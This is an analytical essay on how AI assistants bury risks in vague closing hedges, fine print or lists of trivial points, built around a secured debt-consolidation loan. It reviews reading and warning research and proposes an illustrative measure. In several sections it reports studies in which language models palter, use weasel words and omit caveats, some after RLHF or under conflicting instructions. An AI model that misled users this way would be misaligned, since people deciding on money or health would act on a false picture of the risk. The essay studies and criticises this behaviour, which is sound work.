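# Burying considerations in caveats, fine print and the ends of answers

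## What burying a consideration means and how to measure its effect

To bury a consideration is to mention it in a way that makes readers likely to miss or discount it. A consideration is any fact or argument that would matter to the reader's decision, and in most of the cases below it is a risk. The practice is much older than computers. Insurers put exclusions in small type, and drug advertisements run through side effects quickly over cheerful pictures. AI assistants such as ChatGPT are a new setting for it, because people ask them about money, illness and the law, and the software writes each answer from scratch, including the order of the points, the space each one gets and the wording of any warning.

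Someone who searches an answer for a buried risk will find it, but someone reading in a hurry to make a decision may learn little more than if the answer had left it out. How much a buried mention differs from an omission depends on what readers do with it, so the effect needs to be measured as well as defined.

### One loan, three answers

Suppose a woman owes money on three credit cards and a car, and asks an AI assistant whether to combine the debts in a single loan secured on her home. Such a loan usually costs less than card debt because the lender can take and sell her home if she stops paying, which is the material risk to her.

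With full omission, the answer never raises the risk:

> Combining the debts is a sensible step. A loan secured on your home will probably have a much lower rate than your cards, so your monthly payment should fall, and you'll have one due date instead of four. I'd compare at least three lenders and ask each about arrangement fees.

A prominent mention states the risk plainly, early and next to the advice it qualifies:

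> This could lower your monthly payment, but your home would be the security, so the lender could repossess it if you fall behind. If your income is steady and you stop using the cards, the loan may still be worth it. I'd compare at least three lenders and ask each about arrangement fees.

A trailing hedge is a buried mention in the last lines, usually short and vague. Take the first answer, change nothing, and add one sentence:

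> As with any secured borrowing, there may be some risks to consider, so do make sure it's right for you.

The added sentence is true, and a reader who already knows what "secured" means could work out the rest from it. Readers who don't know the term need the warning most, but they learn almost nothing from the sentence.

### Four ways to bury

The hedge above buries the risk through both its position and its wording, but a writer can use either one alone. For example, if the plain sentence about repossession came at the end of a ten-paragraph answer, after the interest comparison and the budgeting tips, its wording would be clear, but anyone who stopped reading at the fourth paragraph would miss it.

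Small text and links can hide a warning even when it is near the top. An interface might show the repossession sentence in pale grey under the answer, or behind a link labelled "Important information". Both are examples of fine print, which is terms or qualifications set apart from the main message in small, dense or linked text. A link adds a further obstacle because the reader has to click it before she has any reason to think the click matters.

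Vague wording buries a risk even in the first line. Readers can't learn from "There may be some risks to consider" that they could lose their house. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how language models mislead without outright lying, calls such phrases weasel words and gives the example of a product that "may" improve results in "some" cases.

The remaining method is to mix the risk with trivial points. The answer might end with a list that tells the borrower to have payslips ready, check that the lender has their current address, remember that the lender can repossess the home, and allow two weeks for the valuation. The risk is explicit, but it reads like paperwork. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), a method for auditing AI answers, weights each fact from 1 to 3 and reserves 3 for facts whose removal or alteration would materially change a reader's conclusion.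 On that scale, losing the home is a 3 and the two weeks for the valuation are a 1, but the list presents both in the same format.

### Where burying sits among kinds of deception

The philosopher Paul Grice held that conversation works because listeners assume that speakers are cooperating. A cooperative speaker shares the relevant information (quantity), avoids falsehood (quality), keeps to the point (relation) and speaks clearly (manner). In 1992, the communication scholar Steven McCornack based his information manipulation theory on these four expectations. He had asked people what they would say in situations that had led others to lie, and expected to sort the replies into true and false, but the typical reply mixed the two. McCornack concluded that people mislead by quietly breaking one or more of the expectations while the listener still assumes they hold.

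This is how a true sentence at the end of the loan answer can mislead. The woman assumes that an adviser who knew she might lose her house would tell her so at once. When the only warning is a mild closing line, she reasonably infers that the danger is mild. Her false belief comes from the sentence's position and tone, so checking whether the sentence is literally true would not catch the problem.

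The four ways of burying fit the theory only roughly. Vague wording breaks the expectation of manner, and a crowd of trivial points strains the expectation of relation. Cai and colleagues classed buried facts with missing ones, as breaches of quantity. Other scholars objected in 1996 that the theory dealt with broken expectations without explaining how a speaker creates a misleading implication, and McCornack later called it a useful descriptive framework and not really a theory. In 2014 he and several colleagues published a second version, with testable claims about how people produce deceptive talk. *Mapping the Information Flow Within Deceptive Messages* (Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reported the first formal test of that version. In data from two institutions, falsehoods were more frequent than unclear wording, which was more frequent than irrelevance. This ranking measures how often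 people use each device, not how much each one misleads listeners, and AI assistants may not follow the same order.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws the lines differently for language models. It separates fabrication, which is producing false content, from omission, which is failing to provide relevant true information, and pragmatic distortion, which is misleading with technically true statements through framing, selective emphasis or implication. An answer claiming that the lender can never take the house would be fabrication. The first loan answer is omission, and the trailing hedge is pragmatic distortion. Omission and pragmatic distortion can overlap, because the paper also counts withholding important caveats as omission, and a vague enough hedge effectively withholds the caveat.

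The distinction is still worth making because test designers have mostly worked on one side of it. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. All 50 tested for fabrication and nine for omission. Three touched on pragmatic distortion, none as its main subject. Shi and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, since catching an omission requires specifying what the answer should have contained, and catching a distortion requires judging what readers would infer. A test that only checked whether the loan answer mentioned risk would pass it even if the mention were a hedge at the end.

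### The same words from different causes

The same text can have different causes. Shi and colleagues describe an assistant that wrongly tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence. The model may lack accurate information and complete a familiar pattern. It may have access to mixed evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief serves.

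The loan hedge could arise in the same ways. Published financial advice often closes with a stock warning, and a model trained on such pages may end its answers the same way regardless of how large the risk is. Hedging also seems to depend on the kind of question as much as on its content. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) put the same mental health cases to 41 models, and many gave clinicians a consultation-style response but gave lay users hedged, simplified advice.

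Training can also push a model towards soft warnings. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly, and people may rate a blunt warning lower than a gentle one. Liang and colleagues compared small open models before and after RLHF in a simulated shop where users relied on the assistant for product details. After training, satisfaction rose, but weasel words also increased by 26.8% and paltering by 57.8%. Paltering means misleading people with literally true statements, as when an adviser praises a fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risks.

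The researchers then looked at what people chose after talking to the assistant. The loss associated with paltering nearly doubled after training, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their measure of how well the choice served the user. Weasel words became more common but were no longer associated with a measurable loss, so a count of misleading phrases is a poor guide to harm. The study has limits, since the models were small and are now old, and the training rewarded immediate satisfaction. Another AI model also did the labelling, and human raters agreed poorly with one another on the same judgements. The study shows that training can produce buried risks, but not how often it does so in current assistants.

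An assistant's own aim is the hardest cause to establish. Shi and colleagues ask for evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the reader as a way to advance it, and selects the output on that basis. Conflicting instructions can produce a similar result even when there is no such evidence. When Liang and colleagues wrote prompts that made assistants answer to an institution as well as to the user, paltering by GPT-4o-mini rose by 9.7% and weasel words from Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 13.9%. In the loan example, a lender would create the same conflict by instructing its assistant to sell loans.

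Researchers disagree about whether to call something deception when nobody can show a motive. *Deception, trust, and credibility*, a study of trust in negotiations, interprets McCornack's theory as being about intentional violations. Under the coding rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a response does not count as deceptive if ordinary error or benign omission explains it, unless there is also a separate, clear attempt to mislead. Shi and colleagues instead define deception by its result, as output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, and leave its cause to be investigated afterwards.

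The cause matters to a developer because it affects which fix to use. Shi and colleagues expect changed training signals to correct a misleading habit, whereas a system that misleads in pursuit of a goal needs constraints on that goal. The cause matters much less to the woman with the loan, who signs or refuses based on what she read. So it is reasonable to measure the effect on readers first, which also gets around the speaker's defence that the warning was technically there.

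### Retained gain

A simple ratio can express that effect. Retained gain, or G, is not an established measure in the literature, and the figures that follow are invented for illustration. Let O, P and T be the shares of readers who take the loan after the full omission, the prominent mention and the trailing hedge. Then

G = (T − P) / (O − P)

The denominator of G is the increase in the share of readers who borrow when the answer omits the risk rather than mentioning it prominently. The numerator is the increase when the answer hedges rather than mentioning the risk prominently. If 60% of readers borrow after the omission, 40% after the prominent mention and 56% after the hedge, then G = (56 − 40)/(60 − 40) = 0.8. At G = 0 the hedge would work as well as a prominent warning, and at G = 1 it would work no better than omitting the risk. An experiment could estimate G by randomly giving each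 reader one of the three answers.

The ratio doesn't show whether 40% is the right share of borrowers, since the loan is a good idea for some people even when they see the risk clearly. It also needs to be reported with the gap O − P, because a G of 0.8 means 16 extra borrowers per hundred readers when the gap is 20 points, but fewer than one when the gap is one point.

Researchers have long modelled how people respond to warnings in stages. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) summarises these as noticing, comprehension and behavioural response. Splitting G into three similar factors, each relative to a prominent mention, helps explain why it is high or low. Reach is the share of readers who get as far as the warning, notice is the share of those who register it, and weight is how strongly it then affects their decision.

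G = 1 − (reach × notice × weight)

The prominent mention would have turned away 20 of every 100 readers. If reach is 0.5, 10 of those 20 get to the last line. If notice is 0.8, 8 of the 10 register it. If the vague wording is half as effective as the plain wording, 4 of the 8 decline the loan. The hedge therefore has 4/20, or 0.2, of the prominent mention's effect, so G = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and 56 of every 100 readers still borrow.

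Burying a consideration by its position mainly lowers reach. Small type lowers notice, vague wording lowers weight, and surrounding the consideration with trivial points probably lowers both notice and weight. Because the factors multiply, the others still lower the product after one is fixed. If every reader got to the hedge, reach would rise to 1, but G would fall only from 0.8 to 0.6. A reader who decides a week later must also remember the warning, so a fourth factor of 0.75 for memory would raise G from 0.8 to 0.85.

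The formula assumes that the factors are independent, and they may well not be. Suppose half the readers are careful, and they all reach the end, notice the hedge and give it a weight of 0.8. The other half never reach the end, and would have had a notice of 0.6 and a weight of 0.2 if they had. The averages are still 0.5 for reach, 0.8 for notice and 0.5 for weight, but the hedge now works on 0.4 of the group instead of 0.2, and G is 0.6. An experimenter can avoid the error by measuring notice only among people who reached the line, and weight only among people who noticed it. Multiplying factors that separate studies measured on different people risks this error.

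The formula also assumes that a reader who misses the hedge behaves as if it were absent, and that a reader who notices it becomes somewhat more cautious. If either assumption fails, G can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, a hedge that makes the assistant look candid could persuade more people to borrow than leaving it out would. With T at 62%, G would be 1.1, which amounts to a negative weight. There is a hint of this in Todkar's survey, in which 52 participants rated short texts on finance, medicine and AI, some with a disclaimer (a standard warning about the source or its limits). Some participants took the AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty, and one said the disclaimer made the system seem aware of its limitations.

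G falls below 0 when the hedge deters more people than the prominent mention does, for example when T is 38%. Todkar's participants reported slightly more influence from a bold disclaimer at the end of a text (3.40 on a five-point scale) than from a banner at the top (3.26). These ratings are weak evidence because placement had no statistically significant effect, the survey measured reported influence instead of actual decisions, and participants who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12.

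The ratio is undefined when O and P are equal, because the denominator is zero. Ratings of Todkar's AI texts came close to this, at 3.11 with the top banner and 3.12 with no disclaimer. If a warning has no effect in the best position, a worse position can't weaken it, and moving it up the page would not help the reader.

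## How much of an answer reaches the reader

Researchers have timed people reading AI answers, tracked their eyes and quizzed them afterwards, but they rarely report how many people reached the final sentence. Reach, the first factor in G, therefore has to be inferred, and the studies differ enough that the result is a range.

### From web pages to chat windows

Research on reading from screens began with web pages, and its measures are still in use. Dwell time is how long a visitor keeps a page open, scroll depth is the furthest point she scrolls to, and time in view is how long a passage stays on her screen. *TraceMind* (Mei, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Search researchers used dwell time, scrolling and cursor movement to estimate whether a document was relevant, and researchers of online reading modelled attention using reading depth, backtracking and time in view. All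 of these are indirect measures of reading, because a page can stay open while the reader is away, and a passage can be in view while she looks at the picture beside it.

These measures are even less informative in chat. The loan answer, including its closing hedge, is about 70 words long and fits on most screens, so its scroll depth is complete as soon as the text appears, whether or not anyone reads it. Search engines learned a great deal from clicks, but Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) note in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* that people seldom follow the links in AI answers. This suggests that many readers will miss any warning behind a link or a button, such as the one Google has kept behind "Show more" on its AI summaries.

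Some features of chat could lead people to read more of an answer. The box for the next question usually sits below the answer, so the reader passes the last lines on her way to it, and a follow-up question can bring out a risk she missed. But she asked something specific, and once she has read in the first sentence that combining the debts is sensible, she has less reason to go on than someone halfway through a news story.

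### How long people look

Time roughly limits how much anyone can read. *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of chatbot response times, gives the average length of answers in two chat logs on a logarithmic scale. Converted back, the typical answer has about 1,750 characters on compar:IA, a French public site where visitors compare chatbots, and about 570 in WildChat, an older collection of ChatGPT conversations. At six characters a word, including the space, those are roughly 290 and 95 words. An adult reading straight through at an ordinary pace of 240 words a minute would need 73 seconds for the longer answer and 24 for the shorter.

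People often give an answer less time than that. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a chatbot experiment, the median participant began typing about 30 seconds after a message arrived. That is enough time to read 120 words, which would cover a typical WildChat answer but well under half of a typical one from compar:IA. The researchers took the delays as a sign that participants were reading properly, and they may be right about that experiment, since its messages could have been much shorter than 290 words.

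Participants in *Is That Clear?* (2026) had more reason to read closely, because they had to evaluate each response and some responses broke the constraints of the task. One group spent an average of 80.7 seconds before opening the evaluation questions. Another group, whose assistant asked clarifying questions before answering, spent 55.0 seconds. Times varied widely in both groups, with standard deviations of 60.4 and 29.3 seconds. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, with the long right tail that reading times usually have, about 43% of reviews in the first group and 21% in the second lasted at least the 73 seconds that a 290-word answer takes to read.

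The second group also opened fewer source cards, 1.1 per response against 1.6 for the first. Perhaps people who have just explained their situation check less because they assume the answer already fits it. If so, an assistant that asks the borrower about her income before advising her could make her less likely to read as far as the hedge.

### Eyes and mouse on an AI answer

Chang and colleagues recorded where people look when they read AI answers. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker picked a Wikipedia topic, asked an AI model at least three questions about it, and either scored each answer or compared two answers side by side. The models were DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a version of Claude Sonnet. About ten times a second, the website logged the mouse position and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking. The resulting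 dataset, IFLLM, covers 59 workers and 1,336 questions, of which 641 produced a single answer and 695 a pair.

On average, the workers paid more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. They focused on the opening words of the right-hand answer in a pair, but on the upper middle of the left-hand one, around the end of the first line and the start of the next few. They also read the left-hand answer faster. Layout apparently shifts where readers focus by a line or two, so a writer who puts a warning in the first few words can't be sure that people will dwell on it.

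Length made a bigger difference. With a short answer, workers reached the end quickly, reread earlier text, and gave much of their attention to the closing part. With a medium or long answer, their attention stayed near the beginning and moved down slowly. Mouse movements showed the same pattern. So the usual advice to keep important points away from the end depends on the answer being long, since readers of a short answer may look at the last line as often as the first.

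Averages hide much of how individuals read. Individual readers' recorded paths were full of jumps back and forth. When Chang and colleagues sorted the paths into groups, some people read at a steady rate to the end, some read to a certain point and then returned to what they had seen, and some barely read the answer at all. Unfortunately, the group sizes were not published. The sizes of the last two groups would come close to showing how much of an answer reaches readers.

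For quality control, the researchers set a minimum for how much of a worker's gaze fell inside the answer and another for how far into the text the worker got, which was 0.3 of the answer's length. Of 83 workers, 39 missed at least one cutoff, and the researchers removed 24 after also checking the summaries that workers wrote of their conversations. Poor webcams could have caused some of the failures, so the figures don't show that nearly half the workers ignored the text. But the filter removed the people who read least, and they matter most for measuring how much of an answer reaches the reader.

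Several other features of the study limit what it can show:

- Webcam tracking is imprecise. The website accepted a calibration accuracy of 70%, which is probably enough to tell the top of an answer from the bottom but not one sentence from the next.
- Workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation, and they knew they would have to summarise it. Ordinary users face neither demand.
- Long answers overflowed their boxes, so workers had to scroll inside a small window, which is more awkward than scrolling a page.
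- The rating questions sat directly under the answer, and some glances at the last lines may come from eyes on their way to the rating scale.
- 27 workers did 80% of the tasks, so the averages describe the habits of a small group.

The instructions also encouraged workers to move the mouse to wherever they were looking, so the close match between mouse and gaze on longer answers is less impressive. The workers were paid to read about matters of curiosity, such as a celebrity, and someone deciding whether to put her home at risk may read more carefully.

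The further workers read into an answer, the more likely they were to prefer it, although the effect levelled off among those who had read very little or nearly everything. Chang and colleagues interpret this as people finishing answers they like. If so, readers who dislike the advice about the loan would stop early, and they are also the least likely to follow it. The warning would then reach a larger share of the people who go on to borrow than of everyone who opened the answer, so the average would understate how many of the people at risk saw it. The opposite could also hold, since a reader persuaded by the first sentence may stop there. A rating task can't separate these possibilities, because raters have to judge the text rather than just use it, as a borrower would.

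Chang and colleagues then used the reading traces to train small models. Mouse data without gaze data gave the best results. Models trained on it wrote answers about 11% shorter than before, and another AI model scored those answers higher. Shorter answers should make readers more likely to reach a warning at the end. But a signal that rewards the text people dwell on gives little reward to a sentence that few people reach, so a developer who used it could train a model to leave the warning out.

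### Skipped words

Laboratory eye tracking gives more precise data, but on much shorter texts. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people as they chose between pairs of answers on a 27-inch monitor. All of them held at least a master's degree taught in English. The answers came from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and averaged 58 words, close to the length of the loan answer. Each answer fitted on the screen without scrolling.

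Participants' eyes never rested on 51% of the words. Practised readers take in many short and predictable words without looking straight at them, so this doesn't prove that people miss half of what a chatbot tells them. The main analysis also averages over whole answers, so it can't show whether the skipped words were at the end. The figure is still useful as a baseline, because if people skip about half the words in a text they can see all at once, a similar rate in a longer text isn't evidence that they gave up partway.

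*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) studied people who judge AI responses for AI training. On average, these annotators covered 55% of the words in a response, slightly less than the 59% they covered in the prompt. They rarely skipped anything at the beginning of a response and skipped more as it went on. They also skipped more words in the responses they rejected (21.7 on average) than in the ones they chose (15.6), and the paper concludes that annotators often decide before they finish reading.

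This is the most direct evidence that fewer people read the last lines of an answer, and it matters for RLHF, which trains models on annotators' choices. If annotators skim the endings, their ratings depend little on what the endings say. A plain warning in the last line would then score about the same as a vague one, and training would do little to favor the plain one.

### Quizzing people on their own drafts

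Eye tracking records where readers looked but not what they took in, which Mei and colleagues tested with a quiz. They asked 62 people, with an average age of 21, to write a club trip announcement, a roommate advertisement or a lecture invitation with the help of GPT-5.4. Participants spent about 22 minutes chatting with the model in one panel and editing a draft of at least 1,500 characters in another. The software then split each finished draft into single facts, such as the check-in time, and asked a four-option question about each of up to 20 facts.

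Of the 1,187 answers, 306 were wrong, so people failed to recognise 26% of the facts in a notice they had just finished and were notionally about to publish under their own name. Guessing makes that result look better than it is, because a person who picks at random gets one question in four right. If every participant who didn't know an answer had guessed blindly, the share of unknown facts would be 34%. But when participants were least sure, they were right only 10.2% of the time, which is worse than chance. Using that rate instead gives 29%.

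Participants could usually tell when they didn't know an answer, and accuracy rose from 10.2% at the lowest level of confidence to 92.0% at the highest. But they were highly confident in 102 of their 306 wrong answers, and a reader who is confident has no reason to go back and check. Of the 62 participants, 36 made at least one such error. They had revisited the facts behind these errors less often in the draft than the facts behind confident correct answers (43% against 57%).

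Time on screen, an older measure from web research, only partly predicted which facts participants recognised. They recognised facts more often after long exposure, but what they did with the text also mattered. Among the long-exposed facts, they recognised an estimated 75.3% when they had done little with them and 81.8% when they had edited, revisited or compared them. Editing a passage even once was associated with a rise in recognition from 67.7% to 76.3%. People who ask about a loan and then close the window don't edit, revisit or compare any of the text.

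The study tested recognition, and a participant could have read a fact and forgotten it minutes later, which would make 26% too high as an estimate of the text that never reached anyone. Other features of the study bias the estimate downward. The participants were motivated writers who spent 22 minutes on one document, and the software favoured specific facts because generic statements make poor quiz questions. It would have skipped a sentence like "There may be some risks to consider", so the result describes how well people take in the kind of information that is easiest to absorb.

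### When a summary comes first

Some readers never open the answer and see only another AI system's summary of it, in an email digest, a search page or an automated assistant's notes. A warning in the answer reaches them only if the summary includes it.

Position also matters a little in summaries. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four language models summarise 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. They cut each source into thirds and scored how close the summary was in meaning to each third. Average similarity ranged from 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning and from 0.820 to 0.840 for the end, across models and sources. The largest gaps were about 0.02. In 5.94% of summaries, similarity to the beginning exceeded similarity to the middle by at least 0.05.

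These effects are small, and part of them may not be a fault, because writers often put the main point first and a good summary should resemble it. The models, which included GPT-3.5, were also small or already old at the time. But a summary could drop the one sentence about repossession and keep nearly the same similarity score, since the score reflects the general subject of a passage. Showing what happens to warnings would require counting how many survive, which Alessa and colleagues did not do.

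They found that 21.86% of summaries had a different tone from the source. In the news interviews, between 8.9% and 13.1% of summaries turned a negative text into a neutral one, while 7.3% to 8.6% turned a neutral text negative. A summary can therefore make a blunt warning sound neutral.

The order of the documents can also affect how much each contributes to a summary. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) tested this with news articles on abortion. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised 40 sets of three articles, one supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral, in all six possible orders. The prompt asked for a neutral overview that represented every side fairly. On one measure of similarity in meaning, the summary was closer to whichever article came first, by 0.021 to 0.038. Order explained about 7% of the variation in that score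 for the supportive and neutral articles and about 4% for the opposed ones. Scores for the second and third articles did not differ.

Two other measures, shared wording and factual consistency, showed no reliable effect of order. Ma also varied the order of whole articles, not the position of sentences within them. Still, the result gives a modest reason to worry if a search tool combined three pages on secured loans and only the last mentioned repossession.

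The larger losses come mostly from leaving details out, rather than from where they are placed. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the scientific texts they came from. The summaries tended to omit details that limit a finding's scope, so a result about the people in one study read like a result about people in general. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Most models did so even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and newer models tended to do worse than earlier ones.

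That trend ended with the models of early 2025, and current ones may behave differently. The count also measures conclusions that came out too broad, not the share of caveats lost. But a qualification in a scientific paper, like a warning in an answer, makes the message longer and less striking, and a system that compresses text has to leave something out.

Summarising an answer can increase the share of readers who see its warning. That share is the proportion of summaries that keep the warning, multiplied by the proportion of the summary's readers who get to it. For example, if 40% of readers would get to the end of the original, long answer and 90% get to the end of a 60-word summary, more readers see the warning when over about 44% of summaries (0.4/0.9) keep it, and fewer see it when the proportion is lower. None of these studies measured how often summaries keep a warning from the end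 of an answer.

### Reach for a short and a long answer

Reach in G is relative to a prominent mention, which simplifies the estimate. Readers who ignore the answer altogether would miss the warning wherever it appeared, so only those who start reading and then stop reduce the reach of a warning placed late.

Few people probably stop partway through an answer of up to about 100 words. Reading it takes 25 seconds or less, and the workers in IFLLM got to the end of short answers and then went back. A reach of 0.8 to 1 fits what the studies found. The main reason to set it below 1 is that some people read to a point and then returned to the top.

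For an answer of about 300 words, the range is much wider. The review times in *Is That Clear?* suggest that between a fifth and two-fifths of people spent long enough to read that much straight through, and skimmers who jump to the end would add to this number. People who had worked on a draft of similar length for 22 minutes recognised about 70% of its facts, and casual readers probably don't do better. This suggests a reach of 0.2 to 0.7, though the upper figure is less certain because recognition tests more than reach. The evidence doesn't give a value for answers of 1,000 words or more, but reach presumably falls further.

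The loan example assumed a notice of 0.8 and a weight of 0.5 for the hedge. Keeping those invented values, and letting only reach vary, gives these results:

| Answer | Time to read at 240 words a minute | Reach of the last lines | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, up to about 100 words | up to 25 seconds | 0.8 to 1 | 0.60 to 0.68 |
| Long, about 300 words | 75 seconds | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.72 to 0.92 |

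The example also assumed a reach of 0.5, which suits a 300-word answer but is too low for the 70-word one the woman received. With a reach of 0.9, G falls from 0.8 to 0.64. In a short answer, then, the hedge must fail mostly because readers get to the line but don't register it, or register it and borrow anyway.

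## Why fine print and standard disclaimers go unnoticed

A reader who gets to the last line of an answer may still not notice the hedge there. Researchers have studied notice, the second factor in G, in product labels, contracts, advertisements and web browsers, but much less in chat answers.

### The stages between a warning and an action

Psychologists who study warnings often use the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP, which follows a warning from its source to its effect on the recipient's behaviour. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) reviews two decades of experiments and includes an early version of the model. *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter, 2010) describes a later version that splits attention into two stages, because a reader has to turn to a warning and then stay with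 it long enough to take it in. Comprehension and memory come next, followed by beliefs and attitudes, motivation and finally behaviour. A warning that fails at one stage may not reach the later ones.

The closing hedge in the loan answer could fail at any of them. Its source is the assistant that has just called the loan sensible. Wogalter and colleagues report that the apparent source of a warning affects how hazardous people think a product is and whether they believe the warning, so a warning from an adviser who favours the loan is unlikely to cause alarm. The channel is ordinary text. Label designers can make a warning stand out with large bold print, strong contrast, colour, borders and symbols, but the hedge is in the same typeface as the sentence about arrangement fees.

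Whether people notice a warning depends partly on how it looks. In one experiment that Wogalter and colleagues describe, passers-by looked more often at signs with thick, colourful borders than at similar signs with thin borders or none. Clutter around a warning makes people slower to find it, and the warning's length and layout affect whether they finish reading it. Lists hold attention longer than paragraphs. *Why Warnings Fail* (2004), an article in the trade magazine *Occupational Health & Safety*, recommends brevity because users are unlikely to read long messages.

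A reader may read the words and still misunderstand them. Amazeen and Wojdynski (2017) note that many people don't know that "sponsored" on an article means paid advertising. Similarly, the borrower could take "secured borrowing" to mean safe borrowing. If she understands the phrase, her beliefs still affect how she judges the risk. People tend to see familiar products as less hazardous, so someone who has repaid several ordinary loans may assume that this one is similar. Motivation matters too, because heeding a warning usually means giving something up, in this case the lower monthly payment she was hoping for. The last stage is behaviour, such as turning down the loan or asking the lender what happens after a missed payment.

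In G, notice covers the two attention stages, and weight covers every stage from comprehension onwards except memory. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* adapts the model to computer security and cautions that the stages aren't a strict sequence, since people skip some and repeat others. Beliefs can also affect attention. According to *Why Warnings Fail*, people are more likely to read a warning when they already think the risk is high, so a borrower who thinks the loan is harmless is less likely to notice the line that could correct her.

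### Licences that almost nobody opens

Evidence from contracts gives the lowest figures. A common argument against regulating fine print is that a minority of careful buyers protects everyone else, because sellers who offered bad terms would lose their business. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) tested whether this minority is large enough to matter. They examined visits in January 2007 to the websites of 56 companies that sold software and 10 that gave it away, using data from American households that had agreed to let a research company log every web page they opened. All 66 companies posted their licence agreements on their websites, where shoppers could read them.

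In 120,545 visits to the sellers, shoppers opened a licence 55 times, or about once in 2,200 visits. Many of these visitors may not have intended to buy anything, so the researchers also tried stricter definitions of a shopper. In visits of at least five pages, the rate was 0.07%. Among people who started to pay at some point in the month, it was 6 in 3,534, or 0.17%, the highest rate for the sellers under any definition. The median time on a licence page was 29 seconds, enough to read about 5% of an average licence of 2,277 words.

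Bakos and colleagues later extended the study to 48,154 monthly visitors and 90 companies, and again found that one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence. They concluded that the obstacle was the effort of reading and understanding the terms, since opening them was easy. In the first version of the study, shoppers were more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, which they might have had more reason to distrust.

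These results concern a link, so they don't show that people fail to notice text in front of them. Some shoppers probably saw the link and decided not to click, which in C-HIP is a matter of belief or motivation. The borrower also asked for the text she is reading, whereas the software buyers wanted a program and got a contract with it. The study applies most directly to a chat interface that puts its warning behind a link such as "Important information". If only 0.17% of readers opened that link, G would be at least 0.998, however clear the warning was.

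Someone reading a chat answer also lacks the protection that careful buyers might give other buyers. Using the price of software maintenance as a guide, Bakos and colleagues estimated that sellers would gain by offering better terms only if about a fifth of shoppers read the licence, roughly 200 times the share who did. But every buyer gets the same licence, so one critic who reads it can alert the rest. The assistant writes the loan answer for one woman, so other customers never see what it left to the last line.

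### Agreeing to give up a kidney

Putting the text on the screen gets more people to look at it, but not necessarily for long. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 students to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network, and 74% of them agreed to the privacy policy without opening it. Everyone then saw the terms of service on screen, which would have taken about 16 minutes to read. Students spent an average of 51 seconds on them, with a median of 14 seconds, enough to read about 60 words. The terms allowed NameDrop to share data with the US National Security Agency and with employers, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Of the students, 93% agreed to the terms, and 98% missed these clauses.

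The researchers then ran a similar experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 or over, who as a group report more concern about privacy and claim to read policies more often than younger people. *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) reports that 77.6% skipped the privacy policy. Participants spent an average of 81 seconds on the 4,741-word terms of service. This time the terms required users to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ", and 83.4% accepted them.

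People who accept a clause haven't necessarily overlooked it. The older participants believed they were evaluating a site before its launch, and the instructions told them they could have the account deleted afterwards. Some may have seen the kidney clause and taken it for a joke. Reading times give some support to the simpler explanation that people didn't read the terms. In the student experiment, those who refused the terms had spent 90 seconds longer on them than those who agreed, although suspicious people may just read more. An unread clause can also do harm later. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019) found in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* that such a clause still affects consumers who discover that a seller has deceived them.

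Length explains much of this behaviour. The students who felt overloaded with information were less likely to read the terms, and a 4,741-word document is about 16 times as long as a typical answer on compar:IA. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch also summarise a 2013 experiment with a much shorter text. In one group of 64 people, who saw only a checkbox and a link to a privacy policy, almost 80% ticked the box without clicking the link. Another group saw the 451-word policy itself on the page. They spent close to a minute on it, and since a full reading would take nearly two, they had time on average for about half the text. This experiment is a much better guide to how people read a long chat answer than the NameDrop terms are, and it suggests that many readers, but far from all, would notice a plain warning in one.

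### Where people notice a label

Advertising researchers have studied the placement of short labels, which are closer in length to a trailing hedge. Native advertising is paid content in the style of the articles around it, and publishers add a label to identify it. *Going Native* (Wojdynski and Evans, 2016) reports two experiments on the wording and position of these labels. In the first, participants saw a page with a news story and a native advertisement. The advertisement came in 12 versions, which combined four labels with positions at the top, middle and bottom of the page, according to *Consumers can’t tell native ads from editorial content*, a summary from FIPP, a trade association for publishers.

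Participants recognised the advertisement more often when the label was in the middle or at the bottom. According to Netimperative, a marketing news site, eye tracking showed that 40% of readers noticed a label at the top of the page, 60% noticed one at the bottom, and 90% noticed one in an outlined box in the middle of the story. These differences helped to explain why position affected recognition. Readers were also seven times more likely to identify the content as paid when the label was "advertising" or "sponsored content" than when it was "brand voice" or "presented by".

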